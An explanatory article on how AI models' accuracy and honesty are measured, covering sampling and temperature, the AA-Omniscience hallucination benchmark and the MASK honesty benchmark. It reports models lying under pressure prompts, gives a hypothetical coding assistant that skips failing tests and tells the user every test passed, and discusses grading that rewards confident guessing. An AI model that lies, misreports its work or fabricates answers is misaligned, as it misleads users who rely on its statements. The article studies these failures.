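# How accuracy and honesty vary between AI models, tasks and providers, and why they must be measured

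## How language models produce answers and why answers differ

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise documents and write software. Their answers are written in the same fluent, assured prose whether or not they are true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that a language model generates. A hallucination is also called a fabrication when the model has invented the detail. Models differ a good deal in how often they hallucinate.

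For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots on 11 November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, replied that one of the most common meanings was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly a fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and Claude's did not match the initials. None of the replies included "I don't know" or a question about where the user had come across the letters. In genetics, PGGB stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, software that combines many genomes into one graph of their differences, as described in *Building pangenome graphs* (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024).

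### Predicting the next token

Given some text, a model computes a probability for every piece of text that could follow. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the unfinished sentence "The actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic is named". A model that has learned from enough text gives "Kate" a high probability, and completing the sentence this way answers a question. The program chooses a piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This basic loop does not include looking anything up in a table of facts.

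The pieces are tokens: whole words, parts of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts the average token for Claude, the company's model, at roughly 3.5 English characters. The program turns each token into a long list of numbers and does arithmetic on those. Some odd mistakes follow from this. A model handles tokens and has no direct view of letters, which, as Kalai and colleagues point out, suits it badly to counting letters. (It may also have something to do with Claude's wrong initials, though that is a guess.)

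The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one calculated from everything before it:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it. Early tokens therefore strongly affect later ones. For example, "Gaussian" is likely to follow "Polynomial" but not "Perfect". An answer that starts in the wrong direction can stay coherent to the end.

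### Sampling and temperature

To produce text, a system must choose each token using the model's list of probabilities. Suppose the prompt is "The conference took place in" and the model gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.6, "Prague" 0.3 and "Geneva" 0.1. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, which here is "Vienna". Most chatbots instead draw a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces of different lengths. A complete response drawn this way is called a sample.

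Over many runs, sampling gives Vienna six times in ten, Prague three times and Geneva once. Two people who send the same prompt will get the same city with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so their answers will differ more often than not, even though the model hasn't changed.

Temperature, written T, is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they again add up to one. For the three cities this gives:

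| Temperature | Vienna | Prague | Geneva |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

People often turn the temperature down when they want facts, and CSET describes low settings as suited to factual questions. A lower temperature helps when the most probable answer is correct, but it "does not change what the model knows" (*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring*, 2026). If the conference was in Geneva, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of a correct answer from one in ten to about one in fifty, because the model answers "Vienna" more consistently even though it is wrong.

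Two further settings remove the least likely tokens before the model picks one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With k = 2, Geneva drops out, and the probabilities of Vienna and Prague rise to two thirds and one third.

A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so programs usually treat that setting as a request for greedy decoding, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. Greedy decoding should in theory give the same answer every time, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs can still produce different outputs at temperature zero, both on its own service and through other companies' clouds. With several recent models, users cannot change the temperature at all. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many developers' models, lists temperature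 among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, reproduces an error message that rejects a temperature of 0.2 and allows only the default of 1.

### Pretraining and later training

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text. CSET illustrates this with "Mary had a little lamb". Given "Mary", the model assigns probabilities to possible next words. The training program compares these with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) so that "had" becomes more probable. It then repeats the process with "Mary had". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of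 thousands of specialised chips. The text has no labels marking statements as true or false.

The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Given the text "Now I will write a Python function to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit", it may well go on to write the function, but according to CSET, it probably won't produce anything useful if it is politely asked for the same function.

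Developers turn this model into an assistant with further training, usually by combining several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on chosen examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank two or more responses to a prompt, and training makes responses like the higher-ranked ones more likely. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or coding, developers can reward correct answers directly.

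Each developer picks its own training examples, raters and rewards, so two models could have learned much the same facts and still respond differently to questions those facts don't cover. One might produce a guess and the other an abstention, which is a response such as "I don't know". Training affects how often a model abstains as much as it affects which facts the model learns.

### Reasoning mode

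Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and then explained why every line fitted. A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and chose the coffee bean. A model generates these steps token by token, like the rest of its text, and uses them in computing everything that follows. The report also notes that some chains of thought are irrelevant or repetitive.

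How much reasoning a model does is usually adjustable. OpenAI's guide for software developers lists effort levels from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts every level, and GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept "none". The model may produce anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which the user pays for and cannot read. With Claude Fable 5.1, reasoning is always on and the model determines how much to do, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. A model's name therefore doesn't fully describe what produced an answer, because the same model at low effort and at maximum effort is, for measurement, almost two different products.

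### Memory, documents and web search

A model that answers from memory can use only its weights and the words of the question. The PGGB answers appear to have come from memory. Such a model is likely to be less reliable on anything that appeared rarely in the training text or only after training ended.

Alternatively, the user can supply a document. Its text goes into the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time, so the model can read a fact from the document instead of recalling it. Software can also fetch text automatically by searching a collection of documents or the web for passages related to the question and giving them to the model along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Anthropic describes it as a way to improve factual accuracy but notes that much depends on the quality and relevance of the retrieved text.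 Retrieval also adds sources of error, since the search can miss the right page, the page can be wrong, or the model can misreport a correct page.

Chatbots often combine these parts. GPT-5 is a model, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes ChatGPT as a system that combines several models of different sizes with web access and other components. Two people using ChatGPT may therefore get answers from different models, only one of which has access to search.

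### Benchmarks, graders and AUROC

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the responses. One benchmark, SimpleQA, has 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Each response counts as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Researchers use these counts to calculate figures such as accuracy (the share of all questions the model answers correctly) and the hallucination rate, whose formula varies between tests.

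A simple program can grade multiple-choice answers by comparing letters. Free-text answers are harder to grade because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "1.5" and "3/2", so many benchmarks use a second language model as the grader. Kalai and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the grader when they ran SimpleQA. They also warn that such graders make mistakes and sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. A published score therefore depends on the grader as well as the model.

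A test score also reflects luck. A model that would answer half of all questions of some kind correctly will typically score about five percentage points above or below 50% on a test of 100 such questions. On a test of 4,326 questions, the typical error is less than one point. A three-point gap between two models on a short test could easily be due to chance.

A benchmark covers only the tasks it includes. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide announced by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2026, describes automated benchmarks as a common measurement tool that is useful when time or expertise is short but cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will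 be in real use.

Methods that try to detect wrong answers are scored differently. Such a detector gives every answer a number for how suspect it is, and the usual measure of its quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

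Say that a detector gives two wrong answers suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer at 0.9 outranks all three right ones, and the one at 0.4 outranks two of them, so the detector orders five pairs of six correctly and its AUROC is 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

The AUROC doesn't account for how common wrong answers are, so it doesn't measure what share of a detector's warnings are correct, which anyone acting on them needs to know. At a given threshold, a detector might flag 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 400 wrong answers and 50 right ones, so nearly nine in ten warnings are correct. If only 50 of the 1,000 are wrong, the same detector, with the same AUROC, flags 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so most of its warnings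 are false.

### Developers, hosts and three kinds of variation

The word "provider" can mean either the developer, the company that trained the model, or the host, the service that runs it and returns its answers. Anthropic developed Claude Fable 5.1 and also hosts it, but customers can get the same model through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the host may have no connection with the developer.

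Intermediaries such as OpenRouter can also affect what a model does. OpenRouter says that until 22 June 2026 it ignored one of its reasoning-effort settings for requests to Claude 4.6 or newer versions, and that it has passed the setting on since then. A customer who changed nothing could therefore have received answers produced with a different amount of reasoning from one day to the next.

Reliability can therefore vary between models, between tasks given to one model, and between runs or services of one model on the same task. The PGGB case has only one answer from each of three models to a single question, so it cannot show whether Claude is worse with acronyms than ChatGPT, whether all three would have done better on a more familiar abbreviation, or whether each would have given a different expansion if Kalai and colleagues had asked again. Separating these three kinds of variation requires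 many questions, repeated runs, and a record of the model, its settings, the host and the date.

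## Accuracy, hallucination rate and abstention

A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly has an accuracy of 60%, whether it declines the other 40 or answers them wrongly in the same confident tone. The benchmark AA-Omniscience distinguishes between these two cases. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes the results, released it in November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *AA-Omniscience*.

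### Four grades and four measures

A grader classifies every response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted (an abstention). For example, one question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct. "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but less precise than the question requires. "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, the response counts as not attempted.

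Let c be the number of correct responses, p the partly correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions, with N the total. Then:

- accuracy = c / N
- attempt rate = (c + p + i) / N
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / N

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A model that scores zero gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

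The hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions a model failed to get fully right. A rate of 80% means the model gave a wrong answer to 80% of those questions and a partial answer or an abstention to the rest. The rate is easy to misread as the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

The same wrong answers can give very different percentages, depending on the denominator. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 1 September that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2%, an attempt rate of 93.4% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. On 6,000 questions, that is about 4,032 correct answers, 143 partly correct, 1,429 wrong and 396 abstentions. The 1,429 wrong answers are 24% of all questions, 25% of the questions attempted and 73% of the questions not answered correctly. Some other benchmarks divide by attempts, so a figure for "errors" or "hallucinations" means little without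 its denominator.

The share of all questions answered wrongly is the hallucination rate multiplied by one minus the accuracy. For Fable 5.1, that is 0.726 × 0.328 = 0.238.

### How the test works

The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then filtered and revised them. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has more than one possible answer, so GPT-5 narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because the question tested knowledge of the source rather than the subject. Jackson and colleagues tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make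 sure the final set was hard. The scores therefore describe performance on specialist questions near the limit of what models know, and models would make fewer errors on everyday questions.

On AA-Omniscience, models answer from memory, without web search, documents or other tools. The prompt instructs them to give only the answer and to be clear if they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Few people include such an instruction when they use a chatbot, so models may well guess more under an ordinary prompt.

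The grader at launch was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, which agreed with human graders more closely than the three alternatives Jackson and colleagues tried. Its instructions are strict in places. For example, if the right answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library, "1.5" counts as incorrect. The hallucination rate therefore includes incomplete answers and ordinary mistakes as well as inventions. It would be more exact to call it the rate of wrong answers among questions the model did not answer correctly.

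All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom. Jackson and colleagues also warn that questions written by GPT-5 could favour models of the same family. Any such advantage wasn't large enough to put GPT-5 first.

### The launch results

Of the 36 models in the first round, only three had a net score above zero: Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. The table shows four of the models. Its wrong-answer column and two negative net scores come from multiplying out the published rates.

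| Model, November 2025 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |

GPT-5 at high reasoning effort tied for the best accuracy and still gave a wrong answer to about half of all the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, knew far less. It was wrong on about 22% of the questions because it declined most of those it couldn't answer. (Jackson and colleagues put the lowest attempt rate of any model at 42% and the next lowest at 65%. The first is almost certainly Haiku's, since its right and wrong answers add up to 38%.)

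Haiku's hallucination rate was about a third of GPT-5's, but its definite answers (those that were neither abstentions nor partial answers) were no more likely to be correct. GPT-5 gave 39 right answers for every 49 wrong ones, so 44% of its definite answers were correct. Haiku gave 16 for every 22, or 42%. For Claude 4.1 Opus the figure was about 54%. Haiku gave fewer definite answers than GPT-5, which helps a person who can look the answer up elsewhere but does little for a person who needs to know whether to believe the one on the screen.

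### General capability, size and subject

Good results on other tests did not reliably predict a good net score on AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues compared the net scores with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time combined ten tests of mathematics, coding, science and other skills. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but badly on AA-Omniscience because they guessed so much. Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model that scores below the leaders on most tests, had a better net score than newer and more capable models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast. Its accuracy was relatively low, but its hallucination rate of 51% raised its net score. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), lists that rate among the lowest.

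The comparison is harder to repeat today because AA-Omniscience has been part of the Intelligence Index since January 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives it 15% of the total weight, so some agreement between the two is expected simply because one is a component of the other.

Among open-weight models, those with more parameters were clearly more accurate, as one would expect if larger models store more facts, but they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Knowing more and recognising what one doesn't know seem to be partly separate abilities, and developers can change the second without doing much to the first. For example, Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B*, an announcement of a small model of that name, reports that accuracy rose from 7.3% in the model's predecessor to 8.7%, while the hallucination rate fell from about 93% to 37% and the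 net score rose from −78 to −25. Nearly all of the improvement in net score came from withholding wrong answers. These are the developer's own figures, and they don't show whether the new model's additional training or its reasoning mode was responsible.

The ranking also depended on the subject. Across the six domains, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, in software engineering, and in the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

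Some of this may be due to chance. A domain has 1,000 questions on average, and with that many questions the typical chance error in a net score is nearly three points for models like these. The leaders' overall scores are close together, a little above zero, so a different sample of questions could change which model narrowly leads a domain. A jump of nine places is less likely to be due to chance. Jackson and colleagues conclude that people should choose a model by its results in their own field, which seems right if the gap between models is larger than the chance error.

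### Current scores and the move to version 1.1

The launch figures are out of date. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead within days with a net score of 13, and The Decoder's news report *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* put its accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's. Those numbers imply that it answered about 40% of the questions wrongly, about the same as Grok 4, so its higher score came from more correct answers. Claude Fable 5 reached 40 in June 2026, again mainly through higher accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In September, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 44.

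In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1. These were the leaders in early December 2026, according to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), with reasoning-effort settings in brackets.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Claude Fable 5.2 (max), 67 | Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh), 65 | Claude Fable 5.2 (high), 64 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.2 (max), 79% | Claude Fable 5.2 (xhigh), 78% | Claude Fable 5.2 (high), 77% |
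| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium), 4% | Gemini 4 Argon (high), 4% | LFM3-1.7B, 8% |

Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of questions answered wrongly. For Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, the most accurate model available, that share is 79 − 67 = 12%. The model failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly, and it gave a wrong answer to about 57% of those (12 ÷ 21). This is its hallucination rate, which could be anywhere from 51% to 63% because the published figures are rounded. About 87% of its definite answers were correct, compared with 54% for the best model of a year earlier on an easier set of questions.

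Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it was wrong on at most about 4% of all questions. With so few errors, it would have one of the top three net scores if its accuracy were above about 66%. It isn't in the top three, so it must have abstained or answered only partially on at least a third of the questions, compared with about 9% for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 is the better choice for someone who wants as many answers as possible, but Gemini is probably better for someone who can't check them.

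A Fable 5.2 score also reflects a small system of models, because Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.2 with Anthropic's "default fallback", which passes requests that a safety filter has flagged to another Claude model. In the tests of Fable 5.1, the substitutes (Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5) produced about 4% of the output across the Intelligence Index.

Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as before. Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions, which models had come to answer correctly almost always, and the 600 questions it had published in 2025. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new set, and the company warns against comparing the two versions directly.

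Removing easy questions can lower a model's accuracy and net score without changing its hallucination rate. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly, and abstains on 10, has an accuracy of 60%, a net score of 30 and a hallucination rate of 75%. If 20 of the questions it got right are removed, its accuracy falls to 50% (40 out of 80) and its net score to 12.5, although the model has not changed. Its hallucination rate stays at 75% because correct answers are not in the denominator. New and corrected questions can change all three measures. A fall in a model's net score between September and November 2026 is therefore not evidence that the model got worse. The new questions lowered most scores, so they can hardly explain the rise in the top score from 44 to 67, which probably understates the improvement.

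The new set also has a public part that anyone can run. Across 86 models at its launch, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, with a correlation of 0.991. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, a likely explanation is that it saw the public ones in training.

### A model that never answers

A program that replies "I don't know" to every question has an accuracy, hallucination rate and net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have placed it fourth out of 36 at launch, ahead of GPT-5. No real model did this. The ranking was still fair in one narrow sense, because 33 of the models gave more wrong answers than right ones to these questions, and a user who believed every answer from one of them would have picked up more false beliefs than true ones.

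A model that never answers gets a net score of zero, which is far below the leaders on version 1.1, but it still does as well as ever on hallucination rate. In September 2026 the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about a billion parameters, and the third-lowest today belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is not much bigger. Models of that size hold few specialist facts and do well on this measure because they decline to answer. Declining is useful in a program that can pass the question to a search engine or a larger model, but not much use otherwise. The Intelligence Index also rewards declining, because it gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model that never answered would therefore get a third of the credit available for AA-Omniscience.

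A low hallucination rate therefore needs an accuracy figure beside it, or an attempt rate.

### Different misses, different denominators

A model's hallucination rate covers only the questions that model did not answer correctly, so the set differs between models. In November 2025 it was 61% of the test for GPT-5 and 84% for Haiku. For Fable 5.2, it is 21% of the current version of the test. Comparing hallucination rates can therefore mislead, even between two versions of one model.

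A hypothetical model is asked 100 questions. It answers 20 correctly and abstains on 60 about obscure facts that it recognises as unfamiliar. It answers the remaining 20 wrongly because it has picked up common misconceptions about them. Its developer then trains it on more text, and it learns 50 of the 60 obscure facts, but nothing else changes.

| | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
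|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 20 | 60 | 25% | 0 |
| After | 70 | 20 | 10 | 67% | 50 |

The hallucination rate has nearly tripled, even though the new version gives the same wrong answers to the same 20 questions. The rate rose only because the new version abstains less often, and abstentions count in the denominator.

A similar effect may partly explain the high hallucination rates of recent models. Claude Opus 5's net score was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* attributes the rise to the model answering more often when uncertain. That is plausible, but the rate alone can't show whether the model guessed more or had fewer gaps in its knowledge.

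For Fable 5.1 the published figures do allow a check. Its hallucination rate was 72.6%, against 63.6% for Fable 5, which looks like a marked decline in caution. As shares of all questions, wrong answers went from 22.0% to 23.8% and correct answers from 65.4% to 67.2%. Both rose by 1.8 points, so the net score stayed where it was, at about 43. There was a real increase in wrong answers, though a much smaller one than the nine-point jump suggests. (Fable 5's own score had been 40 in June. Artificial Analysis switched to a new grading model in August, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores from the round of updates that included it, which probably explains some of the difference.)

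The cleanest way to compare two models is to take the questions that neither answered correctly and count how often each gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. This requires their individual responses. If only averages are published, it is safer to compare the share of all questions that each model answered wrongly, because the denominator is the same for every model.

### The price of a wrong answer

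The net score adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. This weighting is a value judgment, and it suits some uses better than others.

If the penalty for a wrong answer is k, a model that is right with probability q can expect q − k(1 − q) points from answering and zero from abstaining, so answering is better when q is greater than k / (1 + k). With a penalty of one, the threshold is 50%. Plain accuracy has a penalty of zero, so any guess that might be right is better than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues blame this incentive for some fabrication. The next table shows the launch results under other penalties.

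| Penalty | Answer only if at least this sure | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 39 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 14 | 5 |
| 1 | 50% | −10 | −6 |
| 9 | 90% | −406 | −181 |

GPT-5 scores higher than the other model when each wrong answer loses half a point, but lower when it loses a full point. Their scores are equal at a penalty of about 0.83 points. Jackson and colleagues suggest the half-point penalty as a possible revision, partly so that a model that answers no questions doesn't rank so high. With that penalty, a model that answered every question and got half of them right would score 25 points.

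In a pub quiz, a penalty of half a point or even nothing is reasonable for a wrong answer, because a wrong guess does very little harm. But when a nurse asks for the maximum dose of a drug, a wrong figure can injure a patient, while an abstention only means spending a minute with a reference book. If one wrong dose is as bad as nine right ones are good, the model should be 90% sure before it answers. At that penalty, even Fable 5.2 would score about −29 on the current questions, worse than a program that never answers. Gemini 4 Carbon would beat Fable 5.2 with an accuracy of as little as 6%. AA-Omniscience applies the same penalty to all 42 topics, so a wrong answer about health loses as many points as one about software.

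These recalculations hold the models' answers fixed, which is a little unfair to the models. They are told in the test prompt that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but not how much better. If the prompt specified a nine-point penalty for each mistake, a model might abstain far more often. Testing this would require running the questions again with the new prompt.

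## Honesty as distinct from accuracy

AA-Omniscience compares a model's answers with the facts, but it doesn't distinguish a model that lacks the correct information from one that has it and still gives a false answer. Suppose a car dealer's chatbot tells a buyer that a car has never been in an accident, when it has. If nothing available to the chatbot mentioned the accident, it made a mistake. If the service record in its context window describes the accident, the chatbot contradicted information it had, and a more knowledgeable model would not solve that problem.

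A model is honest when what it asserts matches what it otherwise represents as true, even if that is false. "Belief" is a convenient but contentious word for what a model represents as true. Accuracy depends on whether the assertion matches the world, so a statement can be honest without being accurate, or vice versa.

| | The model believes it | The model does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | Honest and accurate | Dishonest, but true by luck |
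| The statement is false | Honest mistake | Dishonest and false |

A dishonest answer can occasionally be accurate by luck. The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. If a model estimates the rate at 4% but writes "well above 5%" to please a campaigner, an accuracy test would mark the statement correct even though it contradicts the model's own estimate.

### Four test cases

Honesty and accuracy are easiest to tell apart when a model makes a sincere mistake. If a model has learned from its training text that China built the Great Wall mainly as a symbol, and it tells everyone so in every setting, it is honest but wrong.

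A true statement can also mislead. For example, a coding assistant might skip the tests it expects to fail, then say "Every test I ran passed" when the user asks whether the program works. This reply deceives the user, but it counts as honest under the definition because it matches what the assistant believes. The definition is narrower than the everyday idea of honesty, so an honesty test based on it will miss deception by omission.

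A guess stated as fact fits the table badly. If ChatGPT had no settled expansion for PGGB, then its answer, "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", was not a lie, because it contradicted nothing the model represented as true. It was not honest either, because the model did not represent the answer itself as true. The fault is closer to poor calibration, a mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

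Finally, a user may ask a model to play a role. Honesty then depends on whether the person reading the words knows that they belong to a role. A model that writes a speech for a flat-earther in a play asserts nothing, because nobody is supposed to believe the speech. The case is different if a business instructs its chatbot to play a cheerful salesman and customers don't know about the instruction.

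### How MASK measures honesty

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built a benchmark around this distinction. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines lying as stating something that differs from one's belief, intending the receiver to accept it as true. The benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each has a proposition with a definite answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

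The test begins with a pressure prompt, a realistic situation in which telling the truth conflicts with another aim. The model responds to it once. People wrote these prompts by hand because model-written prompts were poor and repetitive. Some prompts give the model private facts and a reason to tell the user otherwise. Others ask it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, supply convenient statistics, stand by an earlier false statement or write disinformation.

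The program then prompts the model about the same proposition neutrally, with no instruction except to be a helpful assistant. One such question is whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. The program poses the main question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, adds two related questions. If the answers conflict, the program classifies the model as having "no belief". If the pressure prompt supplies the facts, the program skips these questions and treats those facts as the model's belief.

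A second model reads every response and extracts the answer, if any, that the response commits to. "Some people say" doesn't count as a commitment. Ordinary code then compares the answer under pressure with the neutral one. The example counts as a lie if they differ and as honest if they match. Evasions and cases of no belief go into a third group. The honesty score is the share of all examples that are not lies, so an evasion counts as much as an honest answer. Accuracy is the share of examples in which the neutral answer is true.

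Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated verdict in 86.4% of them. Because they disagreed with about one verdict in seven, a gap of one or two percentage points between models is weak evidence of a real difference.

According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, contributors also wrote the pressure prompts to defeat a list of seven models that included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. The results therefore don't estimate how often models lie in ordinary use. Between 15% and 25% of the prompts in most categories, and about half of those for disinformation, directly ask for a position that contradicts the model's belief. A user who requests a false press release knows that it is false, and the people it might deceive are its readers. MASK therefore combines lying to the user with a willingness to write falsehoods for the user, and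 I expect developers to treat those as separate problems.

### Results by model

Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models, eight of which are in the table. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. A "clear statement" is one that counted as either honest or a lie.

| Model | Accuracy | Honest | Lied | Neither | Lies as a share of clear statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
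| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1% | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.1% | 27.7% | 33.4% | 38.9% | 55% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 76.7% | 27.2% | 43.5% | 29.3% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.4% | 20.7% | 48.4% | 30.9% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.6% | 20.8% | 53.5% | 25.7% | 72% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 82% |

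Accuracy is a poor guide to honesty in these results. Gemini 2.0 Flash was nearly as accurate as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lied in 48% of examples, compared with 33% for Claude. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2 were about equally accurate, but Grok 2 lied more than twice as often.

Llama scored well in large part because half of its responses fell into the third group, meaning they were evasive or concerned matters on which it had no stable belief. When it made a clear statement, it lied roughly as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model can also lower its hallucination rate by making fewer clear statements.

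In a LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader suggested a score that ignores evasions. One of the benchmark's developers replied that both versions were valid, but that dropping different examples for each model might make comparisons unfair. The developer also thought a model that always evades should count as never lying. That is reasonable for counting lies, but a customer who wants to know whether to believe a definite statement needs the last column.

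Testing a model only once on each prompt also understates how many prompts can lead it to lie, because it may resist pressure one time and give in the next. Ren and colleagues ran the same pressure prompts ten times on most of the models and counted every example in which a model lied at least once. The share of examples with a lie rose from 27% to 42% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 45% to 63% for GPT-4o.

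### Whether more capable models were more honest

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but lied more. Ren and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.87 between training compute and accuracy, and of −0.60 between compute and the honesty score. (A rank correlation runs from −1, for exactly opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones.)

The scoring explains part of the second result. A small model often has no stable belief to contradict, so it can't lie by MASK's definition. Llama 3.2 1B lied in only 13% of examples, half the rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its accuracy was 23%. Its lower rate of lying doesn't mean it was more trustworthy. When Ren and colleagues excluded examples where the model had no belief, the negative correlation weakened. On the ten-run version of the test, it disappeared.

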